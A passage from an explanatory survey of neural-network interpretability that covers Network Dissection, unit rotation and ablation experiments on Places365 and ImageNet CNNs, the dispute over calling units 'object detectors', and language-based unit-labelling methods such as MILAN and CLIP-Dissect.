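| conv5 | 91% | 71% |

The gap at conv5 is 20 percentage points, but the selection of units favoured the human labels. Every unit in the comparison had a human label that somebody had already approved, while the program's labels had not been screened this way. But leaving out the 62 units without an approved name probably also removed the ones hardest for the program to label. The 71% therefore applies only to the units compared, not to the whole layer.

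Zhou and colleagues report that, for conv5 units that detect objects, raters accepted 90% of the human labels and 75% of the program's. For texture units, the figures were 96% and 39%. For scene units, the program did slightly better, with 86% of its labels accepted against 81% of the human ones, but there were only 21 such units.

Some of the disagreements are over how to describe the same pattern. The program labelled one conv4 unit "chequered", where a person had written "windows". It labelled another "crosswalk", where a person had written "horizontal lines". A row of window panes is chequered, and a crosswalk consists of lines, so 15 images might not be enough to decide between the labels in each pair.

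### Rotating the units

A layer of 256 units produces 256 numbers for each position in a picture, which define a point in a 256-dimensional space. Each unit is one axis of this space, and any weighted mixture of units is also a direction in it. An earlier study had concluded that random mixtures of units were just as meaningful as individual units. If that were right, naming individual units would be fairly arbitrary, even when the labels fit well.

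Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the axes at random. For example, suppose a layer has only two units, one for lamps and one for beds, with activations *a* and *b*. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the activations to (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*b* − *a*)/√2. A position on a lamp changes from (10, 0) to about (7.1, −7.1), and a position on a bed changes from (0, 10) to about (7.1, 7.1). The first new unit has the same value for lamps and beds, so neither name fits it. But the rotation loses no information, because reversing it restores the original activations.

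The team randomly rotated the representation formed by all 256 conv5 units of an AlexNet trained on Places205, so that each new unit was a random mixture of the old ones. The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original. With partial rotations, the number of unique detectors fell gradually as the angle increased. The team repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other networks, one trained on Places365 and one on ImageNet. Both lost many detectors, and the Places365 network, which had more to begin with, lost more.

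In principle, the rotation can't reduce the network's accuracy, because the next layer can reverse it. Zhou and colleagues also checked whether a network could learn to use the rotated values. They took an AlexNet trained on Places365 with 50.3% accuracy, froze its convolutional layers, and retrained the later layers from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original units and to 51.7% with the rotated ones. Two layers can therefore be almost equally useful for recognising scenes even if one has far more units that people can name.

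Training tends to line up individual units with things such as cars and beds, and the experiment makes it hard to argue that the units' names are an accident of looking at enough directions. The experiment doesn't explain why training does this, and Bau and colleagues describe interpretable units as "just a hint" about how networks organise what they learn.

The rotation also compared the units only with random mixtures, and trained mixtures can do better than single units. Fong and Vedaldi trained weights that combine all the units of a layer to outline a concept, mainly in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. In conv5, the combination did at least as well as the best single unit for 75.7% of the 682 concepts tested. Most of the exceptions had few training examples or were very small objects. Outlines of objects stopped improving at about 16 units.

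These combinations were learned from Broden's labels, which gave them an advantage. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (2023) found a set of axes without such labels that scored as more interpretable than the original units in two further networks. So the units are much better than random directions for describing what a layer detects, but they may not be the best directions.

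### The "head" directions

The rotation experiment also produced early evidence that top-activating images can mislead. For each of five concepts, Zhou and colleagues showed the best detector among the original units of a Places AlexNet beside the best one among the randomly rotated directions. For most concepts, the original unit had a higher IoU and more consistent top images. For others, such as heads, the rotated direction's top images also looked highly consistent, but the rotated head detector had a lower IoU over the whole dataset than the original head unit.

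Anyone shown only the top images would have called this direction a head detector, and the raters in the human evaluation would probably have accepted that name.

The two tests differ largely in how many images they use. Fifteen images are about 0.02% of Broden, whereas the unit's top 0.5% of activations must come from at least 317 images, and would come from more than 10,000 if about five positions were active in each. The direction could therefore respond to other things in many of the images ranked below the first 15.

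A mixture of units could easily have top images that all show one concept. Suppose a direction adds 0.6 times the activation of a head unit to 0.4 times that of a lamp unit. Close-up faces activate the head unit at 20 and score 12, while the brightest lamps activate the lamp unit at 15 and score only 6. The top images will all be faces. Ordinary faces, with a head activation of 10, also score 6, and from there down the ranking mixes faces with lamps. A random direction in a real layer mixes 256 units instead of two, but one unit's large contribution could still determine its top images.

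This may also resolve the conflict with the earlier study of random mixtures. As Fong and Vedaldi describe it, that study looked at the image patches that activated each mixture most strongly and found them coherent. Bau and colleagues measured agreement with labelled regions over a whole dataset and found a large difference between individual units and random mixtures. Both results can be correct if random mixtures often have coherent top images but respond to unrelated things at weaker activations.

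The head example is limited evidence because it comes from one figure, and the paper gives no count of how many rotated directions had the same problem. The directions were also artificial, so the network's own units may not be misleading as often. But Fong and Vedaldi found a related weakness in the ordinary units of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. They took the best single unit for "dog" and for "train" and computed a separate IoU for each image that contained the object. Many images scored zero, often because the unit didn't reach its threshold anywhere in the image. When they displayed images from across the range of non-zero scores, instead of only the top ones, the unit's regions made sense only towards the upper end.

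Oikarinen and colleagues later tested whether different scoring methods can detect a name that is too broad. They took units from vision and language networks for which they had a best-matching concept, and doubled the number of inputs labelled with that concept by adding the label to randomly chosen inputs, which should lower a good score. IoU fell for 99.8% of units, but precision, which is all that raters of top images judge, fell for none. When they instead removed half of the correct labels, IoU fell for 93.6% of units.

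Correlation outperformed IoU in a test on units whose correct concept was known. The test measured how reliably each method ranked correct names above wrong ones. IoU scored 0.81 and correlation scored 0.88, where 1 is perfect. The suggested reason is that correlation uses the unit's full range of activations, while IoU reduces them to active or inactive, and no single threshold suits every unit.

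### Limits of the vocabulary

Network Dissection can only label units with concepts from Broden's vocabulary, whereas workers in the 2015 study could write whatever they saw. Bau and colleagues acknowledged from the start that a unit would score badly if it detected something missing from that vocabulary. In the extended paper, Zhou and colleagues give "the corner of a room" as an example. A unit that detects it might help recognise indoor scenes and be easy for a person to understand, but none of the 1,197 labels describes it.

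A concept can also be too broad for a unit. Zhou and colleagues imagine a unit that detects the legs of wooden stools. Its closest label might be "chair", but its region would cover only the stools' legs and miss most other chairs. The IoU would be low, so the unit might not count as a detector even if it found stool legs perfectly. In the published list for the Places AlexNet, 154 of the 256 units have an IoU below 0.04, but they may still detect something specific.

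Network Dissection gives each unit only its best-scoring label, so when a unit responds to several things and one of them is in the label vocabulary, the result omits the others. Bau and colleagues' project page lists one unit in a GoogLeNet trained on Places365 as an airplane detector, with an IoU of 0.144, but Zhou and colleagues note that it also responds to white ellipsoids. Another unit in the same network responds to both horses and dogs. Later researchers allowed labels that combine concepts with "and", "or" and "not".

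Zhou and colleagues also point out that the method can't find concepts that a group of units represents jointly, and that enlarged activation maps may be misaligned with the labels by a few pixels. A high IoU doesn't show that the network uses a unit for its answers. A 2020 study of VGG-16 tested whether it does by removing units.

Both papers propose adding more concepts to Broden. This would label some unnamed units, but it would also make detector counts harder to compare with earlier ones. Each unit keeps its highest score across all concepts, so adding concepts can raise that score but never lower it, and a network could gain detectors without any change to its weights.

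## The airplane unit and the ski resort: removing units from a Places365 network

Researchers usually use ablation to test whether a network needs the units that Network Dissection labels. They set a unit's output to zero for every image and measure how the network's answers change.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) used both methods on a VGG-16 trained on Places365. They labelled its units, then removed units one at a time and in groups to see which scenes the network could no longer recognise.

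### Why overall accuracy is the wrong thing to watch

Two studies from 2018 had reached seemingly opposite conclusions about whether specialised units matter. *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) measured each unit's class selectivity, which is the difference between its average activation on the class that activates it most and its average on all other classes, divided by the sum of the two averages. A unit that averages 9 on one class and 1 on the rest scores (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8. In networks trained on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, removing highly selective units reduced overall performance no more than removing unselective ones.

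Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured accuracy on each class separately. In an AlexNet trained on Places365, they removed one unit whose top images show beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Such losses barely affect an average over 365 classes, since a 23-point drop in one class lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

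The largest drop across 365 classes will tend to look dramatic whatever is removed, so the team also removed random mixtures of units for comparison. Removing these mixtures did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing individual units did. Even so, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports only a weak correlation, about 0.22 in absolute value, between a unit's selectivity and its largest drop for any class. Some highly selective units were critical to one class, but many made little difference to any class.

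### Labels from a segmentation model

Bau and colleagues studied the VGG-16 network that the makers of Places365 had trained. It classifies 53.3% of the validation photographs correctly, compared with 0.27% for random guessing. Its last convolutional layer, conv5_3, has 512 units, each of which outputs a 14 by 14 map of values.

The new study replaced Broden's hand labels with a segmentation model, a second network that outlines and names the things in any photograph. One advantage, according to the study's project page, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Network* (2020), is that researchers can probe a network with the images it was trained on. For VGG-16, the team used held-out validation images from Places365, which come from the same dataset as the training images but don't overlap with them.

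The vocabulary grew to 1,825 concepts, although the paper's breakdown of 335 objects, 1,452 parts, 25 materials and 11 colours adds up to 1,823. Most of the parts (1,340) come from dividing every object into top, bottom, left and right halves, so a unit can now have a label such as "person top" or "ceiling bottom".

The segmentation model makes many mistakes, with a mean IoU of 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. When a unit and the model locate an airplane in different places, the unit may be right.

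The team also loosened the activation threshold, from the top 0.5% of a unit's values to the top 1%, but still required an IoU of at least 4%. The looser threshold makes it easier for units to match things that cover large areas, so the new counts can't be compared directly with those from Broden.

By this measure, the 512 units of conv5_3 match 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. These figures count concepts, some of which, including "airplane" and "head", match more than one unit. Two layers earlier, in conv5_1, the units match 28 object classes and 25 parts, so many of the object detectors appear only at the end of the convolutional layers.

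### Unit 150

The top-activating images of unit 150 in conv5_3 show airplanes. Places365 has no "airplane" label, only five aviation scene classes (airfield, airport terminal, hangar, landing deck and runway), and photographs of these places don't always include an airplane.

The unit's IoU with the segmentation model's airplanes is 9.0%. A low IoU doesn't necessarily mean the unit detects airplanes poorly, because the threshold makes every unit's region cover about 1% of all pixels, however rare the thing it detects. If airplanes covered 0.2% of the pixels, even a unit that marked every airplane pixel would have an IoU of at most 20%, because the other four-fifths of its region would lie elsewhere.

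The team then tried the unit as an airplane detector on ImageNet, which the network had not seen in training. Two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are airplanes, "airliner" and "warplane". An image counted as an airplane if the highest value in the unit's activation map exceeded 23.4.

Ordinary accuracy would be useless for this test because always answering "no airplane" would be right for about 99.8% of the pictures. The team instead used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of airplane pictures above the threshold and the share of other pictures below it. Unit 150 scored 85.6%, compared with 50% for always answering "no" or tossing a coin.

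Many combinations of errors would give that score. The unit might pass its threshold on 80% of the airplanes and stay below it on 91.2% of the other pictures, or the two figures might be swapped. The score also doesn't measure what share of the pictures above the threshold show airplanes, which depends on how rare airplanes are in the collection. Still, it is much better evidence for the name than a row of top images, because it accounts for airplanes that the unit misses and is based on photographs collected for a different purpose.

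### Removing the ski-resort units

None of this shows that the network uses unit 150 to recognise airfields. To study how units contribute to the network's classifications, Bau and colleagues removed each conv5_3 unit in turn, without retraining, and measured the effect on every scene class. Their main example is the ski resort.

For each class, they tested how well the network could separate that class from all the others, again using a balanced score on which chance is 50%. They ranked the units by how much removing each one lowered accuracy on the training images, then removed groups of units and measured accuracy on the validation images. Using the validation images for the ranking too would have exaggerated the damage, because the ranking would partly reflect the quirks of those images.

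The four most important units for ski resorts detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing them and larger groups had these effects:

| Units removed from conv5_3 | Ski resort against other scenes | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Chance level | 50% | 0.27% |

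The intact network's accuracy on ski resorts is 31.4 points above chance. Removing four units, fewer than 1% of the layer, lowers it by 17.4 points, and removing 20 lowers it by 27.9. If the network rarely misclassifies other scenes as ski resorts, removing the 20 units reduces the share of ski resorts it recognises from about 63% to about 7%.

The last experiment in the table reverses this by keeping only the 20 units. The network then loses just 3.7 points on ski resorts, although it can hardly recognise anything else. The 20 units are therefore necessary for most of the network's performance on this class and nearly sufficient for it, at least within this layer.

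The removed units also help the network recognise scenes other than ski resorts. Removing them lowered overall accuracy by 0.7 points. Each class makes up 1/365 of the validation set, so even going from recognising every ski resort to recognising none would have lowered it by only 0.27 points. More than half of the loss must therefore come from other scenes.

The team repeated the experiment for all 365 classes, choosing a new set of 20 units for each, and found the same pattern. Removing a class's own 20 units reduced average accuracy on that class to 53.0%, close to chance. Removing the other 492 units instead lowered accuracy by an average of only 3.6 points. Zhou and colleagues had seen something similar in the AlexNet, where removing the ten units that most damaged a class lowered accuracy on that class by more than 40 points on average, while removing random units had almost no effect.

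Bau and colleagues found further evidence by altering images instead of units. They changed a photograph of a ski resort, too slightly to see, so that the network labeled it a bedroom. Activation fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in the units for beds, heads and sofas. Across 1,000 altered images, the units that changed most were those the ablations had shown to be important to the original class or the false one.

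This supports the link between the units and the answers, but it also shows a limit of the labels, because the bed unit became active on a picture with no bed. "Bed" describes what activates the unit in ordinary photographs, but other pixel patterns can activate it too.

### Important units tend to be easier to name

For each of the 365 scene classes, Bau and colleagues listed the four units whose removal most hurt the network's ability to recognize that class. The lists have 1,460 entries in total for 512 units, an average of nearly three per unit. Units that appeared on many lists tended to have a higher IoU with their best concept than units that appeared on one list or none.

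A likely reason is that common objects are useful for recognising many scenes. A tree unit can help with parks, campsites and ski resorts, whereas a unit that helps with only one kind of scene may detect a mixture of things with no name. The vocabulary may also contribute. It comes mainly from objects people labelled in scene photographs, so a unit that detects something common in scenes is more likely to match a label.

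In Zhou and colleagues' AlexNet experiments, however, removing units with a higher IoU tended to reduce overall accuracy less, although it reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class more. The two studies used different networks and different measures of importance, and a unit can be among the top four for many classes even if removing it lowers accuracy on each only slightly. The results therefore don't contradict each other, but they make it unsafe to say simply that nameable units matter more.

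### Whether the label explains the damage

Ablation can show that a unit affects the network's answers, which a row of snowy photographs can't. But removing the "snow" unit removes everything the unit does. If it also responds weakly to white skies or pale buildings, the network loses those responses too, and that loss could explain some of the drop in performance on ski resorts.

The label for unit 208 in the same layer, "person top", is too broad. Bau's doctoral thesis, *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), describes the unit as specific to people wearing hats, and it responds much less to people without them. Removing the unit lowers accuracy on baseball fields and construction sites, where people wear caps and helmets. "Person top" would explain that drop poorly, since people appear in many other scenes.

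"Hat" is a better explanation, but it is still a guess. Bau calls such evidence "circumstantial", because nobody can directly observe what a classifier detects once a unit is gone. The effect of removing units is easier to see in networks that generate images. When Bau and colleagues removed 20 tree units from a network that draws churches, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%.

The labels of the four ski-resort units are more persuasive than a single unit's label. The team chose the units for the damage that removing them did, without looking at their labels, and all four labels turned out to suit a ski resort. However, it is easy to connect a common object to a scene after the fact, and houses and trees would suit many other places.

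A stricter test is to use a unit's labels to predict which scene the network will recognize less well without it. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on units from three AlexNets, giving it each unit's IoU with every concept. For units from two other AlexNets, it correctly predicted the most affected of the 365 scenes in 38.67% of cases. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* also starts from what units respond to, and reports that the more strongly the chosen units responded to a kind of picture, the more their removal harmed its recognition, with a correlation of −0.61. A unit's responses are clearly informative about its role, but the AlexNet classifier still picked the wrong scene in most cases.

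A unit's top images may not show everything the unit does. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) shows that units can respond to the absence of something. A unit might receive a positive signal from an earlier snow detector and a negative one from a water detector. Its top images would all show snow without water, and "snow" would seem a complete description. But the unit might help the network recognize ski resorts partly by ruling out icy lakes. The paper suggests also looking at the images that give a unit its lowest values, measured before the network sets negative values to zero.

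The damage also depends on how the experimenter removes a unit. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average activation did more harm than fixing them at zero. A label can be right even if removing its unit does little damage. VGG-16 has more than one airplane unit, so the others might make up for the loss of unit 150.

Ablating a unit tests whether it affects the network's answer. Testing whether an object affects the unit requires changing the photograph, for example by editing out the snow and leaving everything else in place. Zaigrajew and colleagues later did this with objects in Places365 images.

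## The bus units: a dispute over the name "object detector"

Ablation can show that a network relies on a unit, but it doesn't settle whether "airplane detector" or "bus detector" is a fair name for it. In 2020, Gale and colleagues, most of them psychologists, argued that such names are misleading. They compared several measures of how selective a unit is, mainly in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, and concluded that image-classification networks "do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers".

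Their clearest example is the Monarch butterfly unit, unit 1199 in fc6, AlexNet's first fully connected layer. The fully connected layers follow the convolutional ones and have no activation maps, so each unit outputs one number per image. The team ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through the network and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. Of the unit's top 60 images, 59 were Monarchs, a precision of 98%, well above the 75% that Zhou and colleagues required in 2015.

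But those 59 are only 5% of the collection's 1,241 Monarchs. Another 72 Monarchs don't activate the unit at all, and the rest are spread over its whole range. Their average activation is 39, while the highest is 95.

### Plotting every image

The team showed this spread in scatter plots, with one dot per image. A dot's horizontal position is the unit's activation, and its vertical position is random, so that dots with similar activations don't hide each other. Colours or symbols mark each image's class. If a unit detected Monarchs perfectly, the Monarch dots would form a separate group to the right of all the others.

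Some of the same researchers had earlier found units like this in small recurrent networks trained to remember lists of words. One separated the letter "j" perfectly from everything else. Such units are often called "grandmother cells", after a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. None of the 5,210 AlexNet units that Gale and colleagues examined came close to perfect separation. The best was a unit in the next layer, fc7, that also responds to Monarchs. When images are ranked by how strongly they activate this unit, only 8% of the Monarchs rank above the first picture of something else.

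Class selectivity, the measure Morcos and colleagues used, made the units look much better. Unit 1199 scores 0.92 out of 1, which implies that its average activation on all other images is only about 1.6. The average is low because roughly 597,000 images don't activate the unit at all, even though about 120,000 images without Monarchs do. Of the 2,239 units examined in fc7, 1,487 scored above 0.9.

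Different measures can lead to different names for the same unit. The team generated artificial images that strongly activated unit 183 in conv5, and participants said the images showed dogs. The photograph that activated the unit most was of a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest average activation was "monitor".

The AlexNet comparison has its own weakness, because it tests units only against ImageNet's 1,000 classes, more than a hundred of which are dog breeds. A unit that responded to every dog and nothing else would look like a poor detector, since any one breed would make up about 1% of its active images. This doesn't explain why the Monarch unit looks like a poor detector, because nearly all its top images belong to one class.

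### Three units labelled "bus"

To see whether the problem went beyond AlexNet, Gale and colleagues tested units that Network Dissection had labelled as object detectors in newer networks. Their main examples are the unit with the highest IoU for "bus" in each of three networks, two of them trained on Places365. They tested these units on photographs from ImageNet, whose bus classes are school bus, trolleybus and minibus.

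| Network and training data | Unit | Buses among top images | Average activation, buses | Average activation, other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 494 | 0% | 72.5 | 22.8 |
| GoogLeNet, Places365 | 824 | 27% | 41.0 | 11.8 |
| VGG-16, Places365 | 20 | 53% | 157.6 | 15.2 |

On average, all three units are more active on buses than on other images, but in the scatter plots the buses overlap heavily with everything else. None of the units reaches the 75% precision required in 2015. Somebody who looked only at unit 494's top ImageNet photographs would not have thought of the word "bus".

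The two Places365 units still do far better than chance. If the classes are about equally common, three in 1,000 photographs are labelled as buses, so a precision of 27% is about 90 times the rate from random selection. Some of the apparent errors may also be correct responses, because ImageNet labels each photograph with one main object. If a photograph labelled "parking meter" has a bus in the background, a response to the bus counts as a false alarm.

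These weren't the best bus units available, either. In the extended Network Dissection paper, Zhou and colleagues report bus and airplane units with an IoU above 0.25 in a DenseNet and a ResNet trained on Places365. Three units from two architectures show that a unit with a Network Dissection label can perform poorly on whole images, but not that every labelled unit does.

### A false alarm rate above 99%

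The critique's most striking figure, a false alarm rate above 99% for the Monarch unit, depends on where the team set the threshold and how they defined "false alarm rate".

They chose the threshold that gave the highest informedness, which is recall plus specificity minus one. Specificity is the share of images without the object that stay below the threshold. Unit 1199 has an informedness of 0.82, on a scale where guessing gives 0 and a perfect detector gets 1.

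A false alarm rate is usually the share of images without the object that exceed the threshold. The paper's methods section defines it this way too, but an informedness of 0.82 would then limit the rate to 18%. The rate of over 99% in the results section is instead the share of images *above the threshold* that are not Monarchs, which is one minus the precision.

Even with that meaning, 99% is slightly too high. Since 72 Monarchs have an activation of zero, recall can't exceed 94%, and an informedness of 0.82 then means that at most 12% of the other images pass the threshold. At that limit, about 88,000 false alarms would pass alongside 1,169 Monarchs, so 98.7% of the passing images would be false alarms. The unit's precision at this threshold is still very low.

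The choice of threshold made this almost inevitable, because informedness gives recall and specificity equal weight however rare the object is. The collection has about 580 other images for every Monarch, so by this measure finding one more Monarch offsets up to 580 more false alarms. A stricter threshold would remove most of the false alarms, but the unit finds only one in every 20 Monarchs at the strictest threshold the paper describes, which keeps the top 60 images.

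### Why rarity matters

The same arithmetic applies to the VGG-16's airplane unit, for which Bau and colleagues reported a balanced accuracy of 85.6% on ImageNet. Suppose its error rate is the same for both classes, so that it exceeds its threshold on 85.6% of the airplane images and stays below it on 85.6% of the others.

If two of the 1,000 classes are airplanes and all classes are equally common, 100,000 photographs include 200 airplanes, of which 171 pass. Of the other 99,800 photographs, 14,371 (14.4%) pass. The precision is therefore 171/(171 + 14,371), or about 1.2%. By Gale and colleagues' measure, the airplane unit would have a false alarm rate of 98.8%.

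Precision rises quickly when airplanes are more common, even though the unit and its threshold stay the same:

| Airplanes in the collection | Airplanes above threshold, per 100,000 images | Other images above threshold | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 42,800 | 7,200 | 85.6% |
| 1 in 10 | 8,560 | 12,960 | 39.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 856 | 14,256 | 5.7% |
| 2 in 1,000 | 171 | 14,371 | 1.2% |

The first row matches Bau and colleagues' scatter plot for unit 150, in which 1,000 airplane images stand out clearly from 1,000 others. A plot with ImageNet's real proportions would have 499 other images for each airplane image.

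The even split of errors is only an assumption. A unit that was active on 72.2% of airplane images and 1% of other images would have the same balanced accuracy but a precision of 12.6%. That is ten times the precision under an even split, though most of the images that activate the unit would still show something other than an airplane.

Balanced accuracy and informedness are also the same measure on different scales, because balanced accuracy is informedness plus one, divided by two. The Monarch unit's informedness of 0.82 is therefore a balanced accuracy of 91%. The critics chose this unit as a failure, but it scores higher than the airplane unit on balanced accuracy, the measure used to support the name "airplane detector". The two sides' numbers don't contradict each other, since a single unit can have a balanced accuracy of 91% and a precision below 2%.

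Low precision is the more serious problem for naming a unit, because a name should describe what the unit usually responds to. Suppose a unit is active on every airplane and every shark, each making up 2 in 1,000 images, and on nothing else. As an airplane detector, it has a balanced accuracy of 99.9%, although half its active images show sharks. The metric has the same weakness on real units. When Oikarinen and colleagues removed half of a concept's correct labels, this form of balanced accuracy fell for only 64% of units, while IoU fell for far more.

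A network can, however, combine evidence from several units. On the even split, images with an airplane are about six times as likely to activate unit 150 as images without one. If four such units made independent errors and were all active, the probability of an airplane would rise from 0.2% to about 71%. Real units probably make many of the same errors, so the gain would be smaller, but a network could still recognise airplanes well without any good airplane detector.

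### The case for the defence

The Network Dissection papers already contained much of the answer to the critique. Zhou and colleagues write that matching units to labelled regions "does not gauge the discriminative power of the representation", and they expected networks to spread some concepts over several units. A unit might outline most buses fairly well in street scenes and also respond to trams, vans and shop windows, so it could pass the region-matching test but do badly at deciding whether a whole photograph belongs to a bus class.

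This defence fits the method better than it fits the name. A reader who sees "bus detector" will probably expect the unit to be active mainly when the image contains a bus, and an IoU just above 0.04 doesn't guarantee that.

The defenders also argue that ablation shows the network uses these units. Zhou and colleagues found that removing a waterfall unit from a Places365 AlexNet lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 percentage points, and also lowered it on fountains and hot springs. For more than half of the conv5 units, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Bau and colleagues conclude from their ablations that the object detection in VGG-16 "is not spurious".

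Gale and colleagues accept that removing a selective unit tends to harm the corresponding class most, but argue that this is to be expected if units respond to unknown features that are only weakly correlated with an object. Another unit in the AlexNet experiments fits their account. It responds to trade signs on a white background, and removing it harms the recognition of ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles, so it helps the network recognise ambulances without being an ambulance detector.

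Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, argues that part of a network represents a concept only if it is active on examples of the concept and removing or altering it takes away or changes the concept's role in the prediction. Freiesleben finds both kinds of evidence lacking. Even the best units in the first Network Dissection paper have an IoU of only about 30%, and removing a unit lowers performance on a class by about 8% on average. Because up to 37 units in a ResNet share the label "airplane", Freiesleben expects that removing them all would do little harm.

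That last guess looks doubtful, since removing 20 units from the VGG-16 brought accuracy on a scene class close to chance. But Bau and colleagues chose those units because removing them hurt accuracy on that class, not because they shared a label, so their experiment doesn't directly test what would happen to airplanes.

### What "detector" has to mean

The word "detector" sets a different standard in each of these works:

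| Source | What a unit must do | What a unit that barely passes may be like |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, 2015 study | At least three-quarters of its top 60 images fit one name | It misses almost every other example |
| Zhou and colleagues, Network Dissection | Its regions match a concept with an IoU above 0.04 | It covers 4% of the concept's pixels and nothing else |
| Gale and colleagues, moderate standard | At some threshold, it has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms | It finds just over half the examples, and almost half its active images show something else |
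| Gale and colleagues, strictest standard | Every example activates it more than any other image does | It makes no errors |

Gale and colleagues acknowledge that the choice is partly about terminology and that someone might defend a lower standard. Their moderate standard, which requires both precision and recall above 50%, is not extreme by everyday expectations. It implies an IoU above one third when calculated over images. That is about eight times Network Dissection's cut-off, although the two aren't strictly comparable because Network Dissection counts pixels.

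Their main comparison doesn't test the moderate standard directly. It reports recall at a precision of 95% or 100%, and error rates at the highest informedness, but not whether any threshold in between would pass. For the Places365 bus units, probably none would. Precision usually falls as the threshold is lowered, and only 53% of the VGG-16 unit's top images show buses. To pass, more than half of the images that activate the unit would still have to show buses at a threshold low enough to include half of all the buses. The GoogLeNet unit starts at 27%, so its precision would have to rise as the threshold fell.

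"More active on buses than on most other things" would accurately describe both units. Gale and colleagues describe the Monarch unit similarly, as responding to features that are more common in Monarchs than in other classes.

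## Descriptions written by language and vision-language models

Network Dissection could name the bus units only from Broden's fixed list. Between 2022 and 2024, several teams replaced the labelled regions with models that handle language. MILAN learns to describe units from human-written examples, CLIP-Dissect matches images with ordinary English words, and Describe-and-Dissect uses a language model to merge captions of the top images. All three describe a unit from its top-activating images, as the workers in the 2015 study did, but nobody has to look at each unit.

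### MILAN: learning from people's descriptions

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* built MILAN from about 60,000 human-written descriptions. These covered about 20,000 units from seven networks, including an AlexNet and a ResNet-152 trained on Places365. For each unit, three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers looked at masked versions of its top-activating images, and each wrote one sentence about what the visible regions showed.

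The team trained two models on these. A captioning model takes the masked images, E, as input and estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would describe them with the text d. A language model with no image input estimates p(d), the probability that a person would write d regardless of the unit.

The most probable description is often too general. For a unit that responds to text on screens, for example, people wrote about text without mentioning the screens. MILAN therefore looks for the description whose probability the images raise the most, a quantity called pointwise mutual information:

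pmi(d; E) = log p(d | E) − log p(d)

Suppose people would describe this unit as "text" 20% of the time and units in general as "text" 5% of the time. For "text on screens", the figures are 5% and 0.1%. The longer description scores higher because this unit's images make "text on screens" 50 times as likely, but "text" only four times as likely.

In practice, MILAN's preference for specific descriptions is much weaker. Subtracting all of log p(d) penalized common words such as "the" and led to clumsy English, so the team multiplied that term by 0.2. They also considered only 50 descriptions that the captioning model already rated as likely. With the smaller weight, "text" scores −1.01 in the example and "text on screens" scores −1.61, so the general description now scores higher. A description that is 50 times rarer overall can score higher only if it is at most about 2.2 times less likely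 for the given images.

The team tested MILAN by holding out one network, training on the others, and comparing MILAN's descriptions with human-written ones. They used BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. On the ResNet-152 trained on Places365, MILAN scored 0.31, Network Dissection 0.22, and the captioning model without the second term 0.30. On the Places365 AlexNet, MILAN scored 0.37, Network Dissection 0.21, and the captioning model 0.31.

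However, the human descriptions are an unreliable standard. People who described the same unit of the Places365 ResNet-152 had an agreement score of only 0.17, the lowest of the seven networks. MILAN's descriptions agreed with the human ones more than the human ones agreed with each other, perhaps because MILAN writes short, typical phrases. Its descriptions average 2.7 words, compared with 4.5 for the human ones.

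Bai and colleagues showed that a high similarity to human descriptions can mean little. They gave the same label, "depictions", to 103 units of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-152 for which at least two of the three human descriptions were similar. The similarity to the human descriptions, measured with CLIP's text encoder, was 0.786 for "depictions", 0.777 for their own method and 0.770 for MILAN.

There is better evidence that MILAN's descriptions are useful. Its developers trained a ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes, with the correct class name written in the corner of half the pictures. Its accuracy was 58.8% on test pictures with randomly chosen names. They searched MILAN's descriptions for "text", "word" or "letter" and found that 300 of the 1,024 units seemed to respond to writing. Removing 13 of these raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, while applying the same procedure to all units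 raised it by less than one point. The team used the test pictures to decide how many units to remove, but the gain was still 3.1 points when they chose the number without them.

MILAN is less reliable on things missing from its training examples. It described brass instruments as noodle dishes, and it sometimes gave vague phrases such as "similar color patterns" or described the background instead of the active region.

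### CLIP-Dissect: matching images with words

CLIP-Dissect needs no human descriptions of units. It uses CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures from the internet, each paired with text. CLIP converts a picture or a piece of text into a list of numbers, and it is trained to produce similar lists for a picture and text that fits it.

Oikarinen and Weng start with a collection of images and a list of candidate labels, usually the 20,000 most common English words. The method has three steps:

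1. CLIP scores how well every word suits every image.
2. The program runs the same images through the network and records each unit's mean activation on each image.
3. For each unit, the program picks the word whose scores best match the unit's activations.

The result depends heavily on how the program measures a match. One simple measure is cosine similarity, which compares the unit's activations with a word's scores across all the images. On the final layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, it picked the exact class name for only 15.9% of units when the candidates were the 1,000 class names. Oikarinen and Weng suggest that it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit. Their preferred measure, SoftWPMI, picked the right name for 95.0%. It adapts MILAN's objective as follows:

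score(t) = Σ log[1 + w(x) · (p(t | x) − 1)] − log p(t)

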